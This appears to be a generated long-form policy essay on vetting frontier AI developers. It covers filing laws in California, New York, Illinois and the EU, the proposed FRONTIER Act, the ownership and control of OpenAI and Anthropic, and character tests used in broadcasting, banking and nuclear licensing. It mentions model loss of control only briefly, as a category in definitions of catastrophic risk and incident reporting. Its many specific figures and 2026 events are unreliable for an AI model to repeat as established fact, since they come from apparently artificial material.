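# Vetting the Honesty and Competence of Frontier AI Developers, and Keeping Their Filings Accurate

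## What AI developers must file now and what licensing would add

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2025 the European Union and several US states have begun to require documents from them about how they assess catastrophic risk, what safety incidents they have had and, in New York, who owns them. Nearly all of this information comes from the developers themselves, so governments that rely on it have to decide how far to trust them and what to do when a document turns out to be wrong or out of date. Regulators of broadcasting, nuclear power, finance and the legal profession have dealt with this problem for decades, and many judge applicants' honesty and competence before letting them operate.

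A government's options for dealing with a company it distrusts depend on whether it requires notification, registration or licensing. Under notification, a company tells the government about an event, such as a large training run or an accident, and carries on. Under registration, a company submits its details and keeps them current. The regulator can send back an incomplete form but cannot turn the company away for being unreliable. Under licensing, the activity is unlawful until the regulator permits it, and the regulator can refuse permission, attach conditions to it, suspend it or revoke it.

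Statutes often mix these features. A registration law may forbid a company to operate without a current filing, which sounds like a license, and a notification law may let a regulator pull a product off the market. A useful way to tell these laws apart is by whether an official can refuse a form, a model or a company. A fitness test, a regulator's judgment of whether an applicant is honest and competent enough to operate, has real force only where the official can refuse the company.

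### The state laws

California's SB 53 came first, taking effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They send the state summaries of the risks they find in their internal use of their models. California keeps no register of developers, and no official has to approve any of these documents.

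New York adopted much of California's approach and added a register. Its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses California's computing and $500 million thresholds. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act drops that prohibition and relies on disclosure.

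Every frontier developer within the Act's reach has to publish a transparency report with each new model, giving its release date, intended uses and restrictions. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Large developers owe more:

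- a published framework, which they review every year;
- summaries, in each transparency report, of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part;
- a regular confidential summary of the risks from internal use, which current state guidance makes due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review;
- a disclosure statement on the company's identity, ownership and contacts.

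"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

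The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the scheme. The trade publication The Paypers reported that in November 2026 the state opened the portal through which large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by January 1. The governor also launched a research center at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The Attorney General, who can sue for violations of the Act, announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17.

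The disclosure statement is the closest thing in New York's law to a license. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share of DIGIT's costs. But the Act gives DIGIT no ground for turning down a complete statement. DIGIT does have some room to ask for more, since the New York State Legislature let it decide the form of the statement and authorized rules on further reporting. It could plausibly ask about past violations, but it could not refuse the filing because of the answers. It is also unclear how the state would act against a company that failed to register, since a state spokesperson declined to tell reporters how enforcement would work.

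Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers, its requirements are similar to California's, but it adds independent audits of safety compliance. The audits matter for trust because an auditor can compare what a developer promised with what it did. California and New York require a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, which leaves the choice and the scope of the work largely to the developer.

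### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. All providers must keep technical documentation and give information to the businesses that build on their models, with some exemptions for open-source models. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

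The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider gets no exemption but can still sell the model, because the Act does not require approval before release.

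Europe requires notification before a model is released. After release, the European Commission has stronger powers and can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But no European procedure requires a company to show that it deserves to be a provider.

### The FRONTIER Act

The United States has no federal statute of this kind. The most developed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, a House bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and place developers in tiers by size, taking both spending and revenue into account. Developers in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below it.

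| Law or bill | Training threshold | Size test for heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | None |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months |

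Revenue helps determine which developers get lighter duties, but it is a poor guide to danger. Under New York's rule, a laboratory that spends billions on training but sells little need not provide a framework, quarterly summary or disclosure statement. The FRONTIER Act would cover most such laboratories through its low revenue floor, though one with no revenue would still count only as an ordinary frontier developer. The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. That limit is odd because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a given capability requires.

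Under the federal bill, all frontier developers would publish transparency reports and report incidents. The bill defines incidents more broadly than New York's RAISE Act, whose categories for loss of control over a model and theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cover only events that cause death or bodily injury. The federal bill has no such condition, so developers would still have to report a loss of control that hurt nobody. Large developers would also publish a framework and pay for an annual independent audit of whether they comply with it.

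Section 4(k) would create the federal registry. A large company could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file and payment of a fee. This requirement would apply from one year after enactment or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The statement would give the company's names, addresses, principal owners and three points of contact, and the company would renew it every year, or sooner after a material change. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the companies that had filed. The section's legal effect and much of its wording follow New York's. It contains no ground for rejecting a complete statement and no procedure for suspending or revoking one.

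The bill would require very large developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor, to examine whether their safeguards are adequate. The Under Secretary would license these assessors, not the developers.

The strongest power over developers is in section 8. As the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes it, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model on a written finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination, would lapse after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. A developer's dishonesty would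 not trigger this emergency power, although a regulator who had caught a company lying would presumably be quicker to believe that its model was dangerous.

Section 8 would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That clause bears on a dispute from June 2026, the month before the bill appeared, when critics called federal restrictions on models from Anthropic and OpenAI a de facto licensing system. The label fits where a company needs an official's approval before it can offer a model, because the official can refuse, whether or not any statute calls the approval a license. A licensing statute would normally fix the criteria in advance, require reasons for a refusal and provide an appeal. Informal control can have the same effect on a company without those protections, so both supporters and opponents of licensing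 can object to it.

### Where Congress stands in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act has made little progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page records its referral on July 23 to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and additionally to the Science Committee. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November. By then Democrats had won majorities in both chambers for the Congress starting in January, and Trahan was rewriting the bill.

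Rep. Lori Trahan's main change to the July bill concerns state law. Section 9 of the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and her office named California's, New York's and Illinois's laws as its targets. On November 19 she released an outline that would instead set a federal minimum and let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text had not been published by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, adds that the new version would widen incident reporting and impose disclosure and audit duties on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the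 changes. For developers, the practical question is whether a federal registry would replace New York's or be added to it.

The Senate proposal closest to licensing was a draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. According to a Reuters account relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. A license keeps a model off the market until an official approves it, whereas a blocking power lets the model go out unless an official steps in. An agency short of staff or information would therefore allow the release by doing nothing.

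The three senators have not published any text. Their talks had stalled by September 29, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has a rival plan. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write safety standards, government and outside testers examine models continuously, and auditors confirm compliance, as Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) described it in October. Her plan also lacks legislative text. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would bar the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until a federal agency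 exists to guard against the risks.

By December 4, lawmakers had not agreed on the core ideas or on whether to override state law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). President Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, and any bill would need either his signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the session ends in early January has to start again in the next one.

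### The argument over licensing

Proposals to license AI developers are older than any of the American laws that require filings from them. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licenses.

Two months later, Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues made the fullest early case for the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear without warning during development, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and that capabilities spread quickly after release. Because penalties come too late for such harm, a government might require a license to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. They reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and warned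 that it could burden the systems of 2023 out of proportion to their risks.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing in their bipartisan framework of September 2023. An independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, on condition that they maintained programs for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a more detailed model bill that sorted AI systems by level of concern and required a permit from a new federal agency for the more dangerous ones.

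In October 2023 President Biden imposed a lighter requirement than licensing, ordering companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to notify the Commerce Department and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state laws use the same threshold.

Opponents of licensing worry first about who would benefit. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that the licensing proposals would concentrate the most powerful models in a few companies and governments and shut out the independent researchers who might find the flaws. The chief executive of a leading company had asked for the license, which added to this worry. The objection is weaker against a rule that covers only companies that spend a billion dollars on development, since the cost of computing already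 keeps small entrants out. It is stronger against a rule that would cover models whose weights anyone can download.

Deciding what the regulator would test is a harder problem. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and cautioned against rushing into heavy regulation before anyone had established whether these tools were technically and institutionally feasible. A nuclear regulator can compare a reactor design with established engineering standards, but no comparable test shows that an AI model is safe. A licensing agency would therefore rely heavily on the developer's own evaluations.

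That is a serious argument against licensing AI models. It applies less clearly to licensing companies, because the less a regulator can verify for itself, the more it must rely on the company's honesty and competence.

### No test of character

None of the regimes described here is known to test a developer's character, which in licensing law means an applicant's record of honesty and of obeying rules. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act contain no such test. None appears in the available summary of Illinois's SB 315, in the FRONTIER Act's registration clause, or in the sponsors' account of that act's remaining sections. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework proposed a license but tied it to the programs a company maintained. These laws address honesty mainly by punishing particular false statements after a company has made them. A developer with a history of deceiving regulators could register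 in New York on the same terms as one with a clean record.

New York's Department of Financial Services, DIGIT's parent, already licenses virtual-currency businesses under rules that require the superintendent to investigate each applicant's character and general fitness. The New York State Legislature could have used those rules as a model, but it gave the department no such power over AI developers.

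## Who is vetted: the company, its owners and its managers

A regulator that tests character has to decide whose character to examine. New York's virtual-currency rules require background reports on an applicant's principal officers and largest shareholders, as well as information about the company itself. One reason to examine people is that a company makes its statements through its staff, and a habit such as hiding bad test results comes from the people who run it. Another is that an executive whom one regulator has caught lying can start a new company with a clean record. And if the law looks only at the company, new owners and managers can inherit an approval that their predecessors earned.

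Regulators can choose whom to vet in three ways. They can set an ownership threshold and examine everyone above it, which takes little work because share registers are easy to check. They can examine whoever has the power to control the company through votes, appointment rights or contracts, though this takes more judgment. Or they can designate certain jobs and examine whoever holds them.

### New York's ownership list

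New York uses an ownership test, but only to decide whom a developer must disclose. Under section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a privately held developer must name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it. It must also name anyone who held such a stake in the previous five years, so an owner with a bad record cannot avoid being named by selling just before the filing. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer must name only current holders of 50% or more.

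The statement also names three contacts to receive the state's inquiries. Section 1428 does not require the names of directors or executives, although DIGIT could use its power over the form to request them.

The legislature may have chosen the 50% figure because federal securities law already puts most large holdings in listed companies on public record, where DIGIT could look them up. But New York's penalty for false disclosure covers only what a developer tells DIGIT, so misleading ownership information in a federal filing would be a matter for federal regulators. Few listed companies have a 50% holder. If the developer is a subsidiary of a listed company, as Google is of Alphabet, the list would include only the parent.

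### Who appears for OpenAI

OpenAI is still private. On June 8, 2026, it announced that it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing, as Mint reported in *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* (2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out listing that year, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* (2026). The 5% rule will therefore apply to OpenAI when New York's law takes effect.

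The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation would be on the list. After the October 2025 restructuring, it held 26% of the operating company, OpenAI Group, and a warrant for more shares if the company's value passed a set milestone (Transformer, *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*). In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which would have diluted the Foundation's stake to about 22% if it received no new shares. Microsoft, which held roughly 27% at the restructuring, would also be on the list, and SoftBank probably would be too. SoftBank was among the investors in the $11 billion OpenAI raised in November, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

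Altman would not appear. He turned down equity when the founders set up the company's ownership structure and now regrets it, as NDTV Profit reported in *$30 Billion Mistake?* (2026). His co-founder Greg Brockman would not appear either, because his stake, worth nearly $30 billion earlier in the year, was about 3.5% of the company at its March valuation.

The list also gives little information about the Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every member of OpenAI Group's board, and Altman sits on the Foundation's board. A nonprofit has no shareholders to name, so New York would learn that the Foundation owns a large stake without learning who directs it. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was joining its board, but an ownership list would not show this change to the body that controls the company.

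### Who appears for Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, six weeks before New York's law takes effect. Going public moves the company from the 5% rule to the 50% rule and removes its two largest outside shareholders from the list. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the size of their stakes, based on the final prospectus.

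Control of Anthropic depends mainly on two special shares, not on who owns most of its stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes these shares, which carry no claim on profits. The seven co-founders hold one through a company called Founder LLC, and that share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The other share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. It lets the trust elect four of the seven directors, as The Tech Portal reported in *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

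| Person or body | Stake or power in Anthropic | Named if Anthropic were private (5% rule)? | Named now (50% rule)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% of the stock, no votes | Yes | No |
| Google | 13.4% of the stock, no votes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Below 5%; also a cloud partner | No | No |
| Founder LLC | 50.1% of general votes, no economic rights | Only if votes count as an "interest" | Only if votes count as an "interest" |
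| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | Probably not | Probably not |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | 3.6% of Class A stock before the offering | No | No |

Section 1428 does not define "interest". If the word means a share of the company's value, Anthropic could file a complete and truthful statement that names no owner. If it includes voting power, Founder LLC exceeds the threshold by a tenth of a percentage point. DIGIT could define the term in its instructions for the form.

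Even the 5% rule misses large shareholders in companies of this size. At the offering price, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so an investor would need a stake of about $55 billion to reach the threshold. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) put the stakes of the venture firms ICONIQ Capital and Menlo Ventures at about $17 billion and more than $14 billion, both far below that. Financial Express reported that each of the seven founders held 3.6% to 3.7% of the Class A stock before the offering, which is also under 5%. Together they held about a quarter of it, but New York's section does not specify whether people who vote as a group count as one owner.

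A business partner such as Microsoft can matter more to a developer than its shareholding suggests. Sales of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $121 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon over the next several years, whether or not it uses the computing power. As Lichtenberg notes, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these partners are also competitors and may put their own computing needs first. A regulator might want to know whether such a partner had pressed for an early release, but would have no reason to ask if it looked only at a list of owners.

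### Control without ownership

Under American broadcasting law, control of a station does not depend only on share ownership. Section 310(d) of the Communications Act says nobody may transfer a station license, or control of a company that holds one, until the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) finds that the transfer serves the public interest. The rule covers indirect and involuntary transfers, so the sale of a parent company or the death of a controlling shareholder can trigger a review. To determine who controls a station, the FCC examines who actually decides its programming, staffing and finances, which can be a minority shareholder.

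The FCC's separate limits on media ownership treat officers, directors and most holders of at least 5% of the votes as owners. An investor without votes also counts as an owner if its equity and loans together exceed 33% of a station's assets and it supplies more than 15% of the station's weekly programming. Neither Amazon nor Google owns 33% of Anthropic, but an AI regulator could consider an investor's capital together with its role as a supplier, and set its own thresholds.

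Banking law uses ownership thresholds to determine which buyers need vetting, then leaves the regulator to judge whether they are fit. The Change in Bank Control Act requires a buyer to give 60 days' notice before taking control of an insured bank. A buyer with 25% of any class of voting shares has control, and regulators presume control at 10% if the bank's shares are publicly registered or nobody else holds more. The regulator can block the purchase if it doubts the competence, experience or integrity of the buyer or of the managers the buyer plans to install.

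So public trading makes the banking test stricter but New York's AI test looser. The bank regulators have the better argument, because a 10% shareholder has more influence when thousands of small investors hold the rest.

The Bank Holding Company Act, which governs companies that buy banks, also treats the power to elect a majority of directors as control. A similar rule for AI developers would cover the OpenAI Foundation and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the 25% voting test would cover Founder LLC. Amazon and Google would be covered only if the regulator found that they had a controlling influence by other means.

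Control of an AI company can also change without a sale. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) describes a clause that applies if fewer than three of Anthropic's founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days. A 450-day transition then begins, after which the company cancels the founders' special share. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees can overrule the trust for now, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. A review triggered only by share purchases would not cover that handover. New York requires a new statement after a material change to the reported information, but the state has no power to approve or block the change.

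### Regulating the company rather than the model

Vetting owners and managers makes sense only if the law regulates companies. Many proposals for AI regulation instead cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Dean Ball (who later joined the White House science office) and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue against that approach. They would base coverage on the developer, for example on its yearly spending on AI research or computing.

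Their case rests partly on what happened after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier safety bill, in September 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI's next frontier model, o1, improved largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and through using more computing time to answer each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill.

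Training computation is also hard to count. Regulators would have to decide whether to include failed training runs, or the computing used to generate artificial training data. If one model designs a successor that takes less computation to train, they would have to decide whether the successor has the same status. States could answer these questions differently, and developers could design their training to stay just below the threshold.

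Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation to address a developer's procedures and activities as a whole, because some risks don't depend on the properties of a particular model. For example, a developer has to protect its algorithmic secrets and watch for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems. They point to banking and insurance, where products change quickly and the law regulates the firm. They take no position on how strict the rules should be, so they support regulating the firm, which a fitness test requires, without endorsing the test.

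Spending is also an imperfect trigger. A small laboratory that developed dangerous capabilities cheaply would not meet it, and a large one could avoid it by dividing its spending among affiliates, unless the law counted their spending together. The FRONTIER Act counts AI development spending as well as computing power, so it is closer to the Carnegie proposal than New York's law is.

### The British model: vetting by job

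The United Kingdom's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms, attaches duties to specific jobs. The regulators have designated certain posts as "senior management functions", including chief executive, chair of the board, chief risk officer, head of finance and head of compliance.

The bank first asks the candidate's employers of the past six years for references. Employers that are regulated firms must disclose any breach of the conduct rules and any finding that the person was unfit. They must also update the reference if serious information emerges later. This makes it harder for a manager to leave quietly before an investigation ends and start again elsewhere.

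The bank then applies to the regulators, and the candidate cannot take up the post until they approve. They must be satisfied that the candidate is fit and proper, a test that covers honesty as well as competence. The application comes with a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business the new officer will manage. The bank must send a revised statement if those responsibilities change significantly.

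Each year the bank must consider whether its senior managers are still fit and tell the regulator if it finds grounds for withdrawing approval. If the bank breaks a rule in an area a senior manager was responsible for, the regulator can penalize the manager personally, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

Banks must themselves certify the fitness of a larger group of employees, whose work could seriously harm the firm or its customers, and renew each certificate every year. These employees don't need the regulator's approval, which saves the regulator work but leaves the judgment to the employer. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed cutting the number of posts that need prior approval and removing the certification rules from statute so that regulators could write lighter ones. An AI regime that copied the British rules in full would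 take on burdens that Britain has been trying to reduce.

Under a narrower rule in American banking law, a bank in financial trouble must notify its regulator before it appoints a director or senior executive, and the regulator can object. An AI law could likewise require prior approval of appointments only for developers that had already filed false information.

### Which posts an AI regime would cover

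Titles are a poor guide to responsibility at AI companies. Anthropic has a chief compute officer, a chief science officer and a chief architect, and none of these titles shows who can stop a release. The law would have to define each post by the decisions its holder makes, and the company would then name the person who makes them. A workable list might be:

| Post | What its holder would answer for |
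|---|---|
| Chief executive | The company's filings as a whole, and any decision to overrule the other posts |
| Head of release decisions | Whether a model goes to customers or into internal use, and on what conditions |
| Head of training | Starting, pausing and stopping large training runs |
| Head of evaluation | Complete and accurate reports of dangerous-capability tests |
| Head of security | Protecting model weights and algorithmic secrets from thieves and insiders |
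| Head of incident response | Finding safety incidents and reporting them on time |
| Head of regulatory filings | Collecting the facts behind each filing and correcting errors |
| Chair of the board, and the directors or trustees of any controlling body | Supervising the chief executive |

The list includes the head of training because some risks arise before anyone outside the company can use a model. It includes trustees and foundation directors because they can replace the people who run the company. The workload would be modest, since Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American companies at the frontier. Vetting the seven executive posts at each would cover 35 to 70 people, plus the chairs, trustees and foundation directors.

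The list could, however, expose safety staff more than the executives who overrule them. A head of evaluation writes reports and signs off on tests, and investigators can later compare those documents with what happened. A chief executive who insists on a launch date may do so in an unrecorded conversation. Careful people might therefore refuse the evaluation job, leaving it to someone more willing to please management.

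British experience gives some support to this worry. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to manage the project's outsourcing properly. Regulators announced no fine against the person who was chief executive during the move. But in 2018 they did fine Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower.

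Careful drafting can reduce the problem. The head of evaluation should be responsible for the accuracy and completeness of the results, but never for whether the model was safe to release. A named executive with the authority to refuse release should make that decision. If the chief executive can overrule a refusal, the law should require written reasons, which the company would keep for the regulator. British firms already have to tell the regulator when an approved manager leaves and explain any dismissal. The same rule would make it riskier for an AI company to remove a head of evaluation who had reported bad news. It would do less to stop an executive from choosing evaluators who agree with him, so that he never has to overrule them.

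## How regulators judge honesty

A regulator can use a list of owners and managers to decide whom to examine, but not to judge whether those people are honest. Regulators that test honesty usually start by requiring applicants to disclose events such as convictions, lawsuits, disciplinary findings and, in some industries, dismissals. They then decide which of these events matter, weigh their age and seriousness, and hold a hearing if the facts are in dispute. The rules differ most on which conduct counts and which side has to prove its case.

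### Broadcasting: truthfulness and reliability

Section 308(b) of the Communications Act lets the FCC require facts about the "character" of anyone who applies for a station license or renewal, but the Act does not define the word. Brown writes in *Character and Candor Requirements for FCC Licensees* that the FCC could hardly have ignored bad character even without this clause, because it must decide whether each license serves the public interest. For decades the agency had no written policy on character, and its decisions were sometimes inconsistent.

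In a 1986 policy, the FCC narrowed the test to two traits, truthfulness and reliability, to predict whether an applicant would tell the agency the truth and follow its rules. The FCC counted violations of the Communications Act and its own rules. It counted other misconduct only if a court or another agency had already found that the applicant had lied to the government, committed a crime of dishonesty or broken competition law in broadcasting. The one exception was conduct so bad that it would "shock the conscience".

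The policy excluded civil consent decrees and crimes unrelated to the FCC, even murder, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. The agency's new chairman, Alfred Sikes, told Congress that broadcasters should meet a higher standard. In May 1990 the FCC made every felony conviction relevant, reasoning that someone willing to commit a felony may also be willing to break FCC rules. The FCC later ordered a hearing on several Alabama stations because their owner had committed felony ethics violations as a state legislator, according to Broadcast Law Blog.

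A conviction does not automatically disqualify an applicant. The FCC considers whether the misconduct was willful, how often it happened, how recent and serious it was, and whether owners or managers took part. It also considers any attempt to remedy the misconduct, the applicant's record of obeying FCC rules, and evidence of reform.

A case from El Paso, Texas, shows how the FCC moves from suspicion to a hearing. In 2022 Luz Maria Rygaard bought the company behind three radio stations for $10,000. A year later she asked the FCC to let her sell it for the same price to Lorena Toscano, a Mexican citizen. The application did not mention that the two were cousins, or that a company Toscano owned was already programming the stations. Toscano had also paid nearly $2 million for the right to collect a debt of about $2.45 million from the stations' parent company.

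FCC staff asked Rygaard for documents showing that she controlled the stations, and she produced 20 pages. In its *Hearing Designation Order* (2026), the FCC's Media Bureau found "substantial and material questions" about who controlled them and whether both women had been candid. Such questions meet the statutory threshold for a hearing but are not a finding that anyone lied. The bureau also froze the sale, because an owner who sold during the case would escape the penalty.

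Who bears the burden of proof depends on the type of case. In a hearing on an application, including a renewal, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nature of the hearing proceeding; burden of proof* puts it on the applicant unless the order calling the hearing says otherwise. In a revocation, the Communications Act puts it on the FCC. A regulator that can choose when a license comes up for renewal can therefore affect which side bears the burden.

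### RKO General and the duty of candor

The best-known character case involved RKO General, which owned television stations in Boston, Los Angeles and New York. Its parent, General Tire, had paid bribes abroad and kept secret cash funds for political contributions at home. In 1980 the FCC refused to renew all three licenses. In *RKO General, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1981), the D.C. Circuit upheld only the Boston refusal and rejected most of the FCC's reasons.

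One of the FCC's reasons for disqualifying RKO was that RKO and General Tire had steered business to companies that advertised on RKO's stations. The court objected that this conduct dated from the early 1960s, that the law had been unclear at the time, and that the FCC had excused much the same conduct in an earlier RKO case. The FCC had also found that RKO knowingly filed false financial reports. RKO had sworn that the errors were unintentional, and the court held that the agency could not reject that claim without a hearing where witnesses could testify. The FCC had not considered General Tire's bribery enough to disqualify RKO, but the court allowed the agency to give it some weight.

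RKO lost its Boston license because it had left facts out of its filings. When a rival applicant raised the bribery allegations in late 1975, General Tire had been answering questions from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for months. RKO nevertheless told the FCC that the charges had no foundation. It did not tell the FCC when the SEC opened a formal investigation in February 1976, and it reported the SEC's preliminary findings about three months after General Tire had told its own shareholders. RKO argued that its statements were technically correct and had misled nobody. The court replied that a license applicant, unlike an ordinary party to a lawsuit, must volunteer the facts the agency needs. It excused the lack of a formal hearing on this point because RKO's own documents proved the omissions.

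Courts have continued to treat deceiving the regulator as worse than most underlying misconduct. *Contemporary Media, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 2000) involved Michael Rice, the sole owner of several radio companies, who had sexually abused five children. After his arrest, his companies told the FCC that he had no "managerial, policy, or consultative role". A year later they reported no change in his status but dropped the word "consultative". Rice was in fact giving orders about programming and staff. In court, the companies argued that the missing word should have alerted the agency, but they conceded that intentional misrepresentation alone would justify revoking their licenses. The court upheld the revocation.

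The court also held that revocation was not a punishment. The FCC takes away a license because it can no longer trust the holder, so the constitutional limit on excessive fines does not apply. This distinction would matter for an AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, because being refused a license could cost it far more than any fine.

### Nuclear power: character and safety

Section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act likewise lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ask about an applicant's character, along with its technical and financial qualifications. The NRC considers whether the applicant's conduct has a rational connection to running a reactor safely, rather than using a closed list of misconduct. This makes its test broader than the FCC's in some respects and narrower in others.

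The South Texas Project was a pair of reactors that Houston Lighting & Power was building with a contractor, Brown & Root. In 1980 the NRC fined the utility $100,000 after investigators found, among other failures, that construction workers had intimidated quality inspectors. The NRC warned that "abdication of knowledge" could by itself justify refusing a license, so a company could not protect itself by failing to find out what was happening on its site, even if a contractor was doing the work. The same principle would apply to an AI executive who arranged not to hear about bad test results.

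The licensing board then split the character inquiry into two questions: whether the utility's past record alone would show that it was unfit, and whether it had since done enough to show that it was now fit. By then the utility had replaced Brown & Root and reorganized its own management. In 1984 the board decided that the record did not justify denying a license on grounds of character or competence, and both reactors later began operating.

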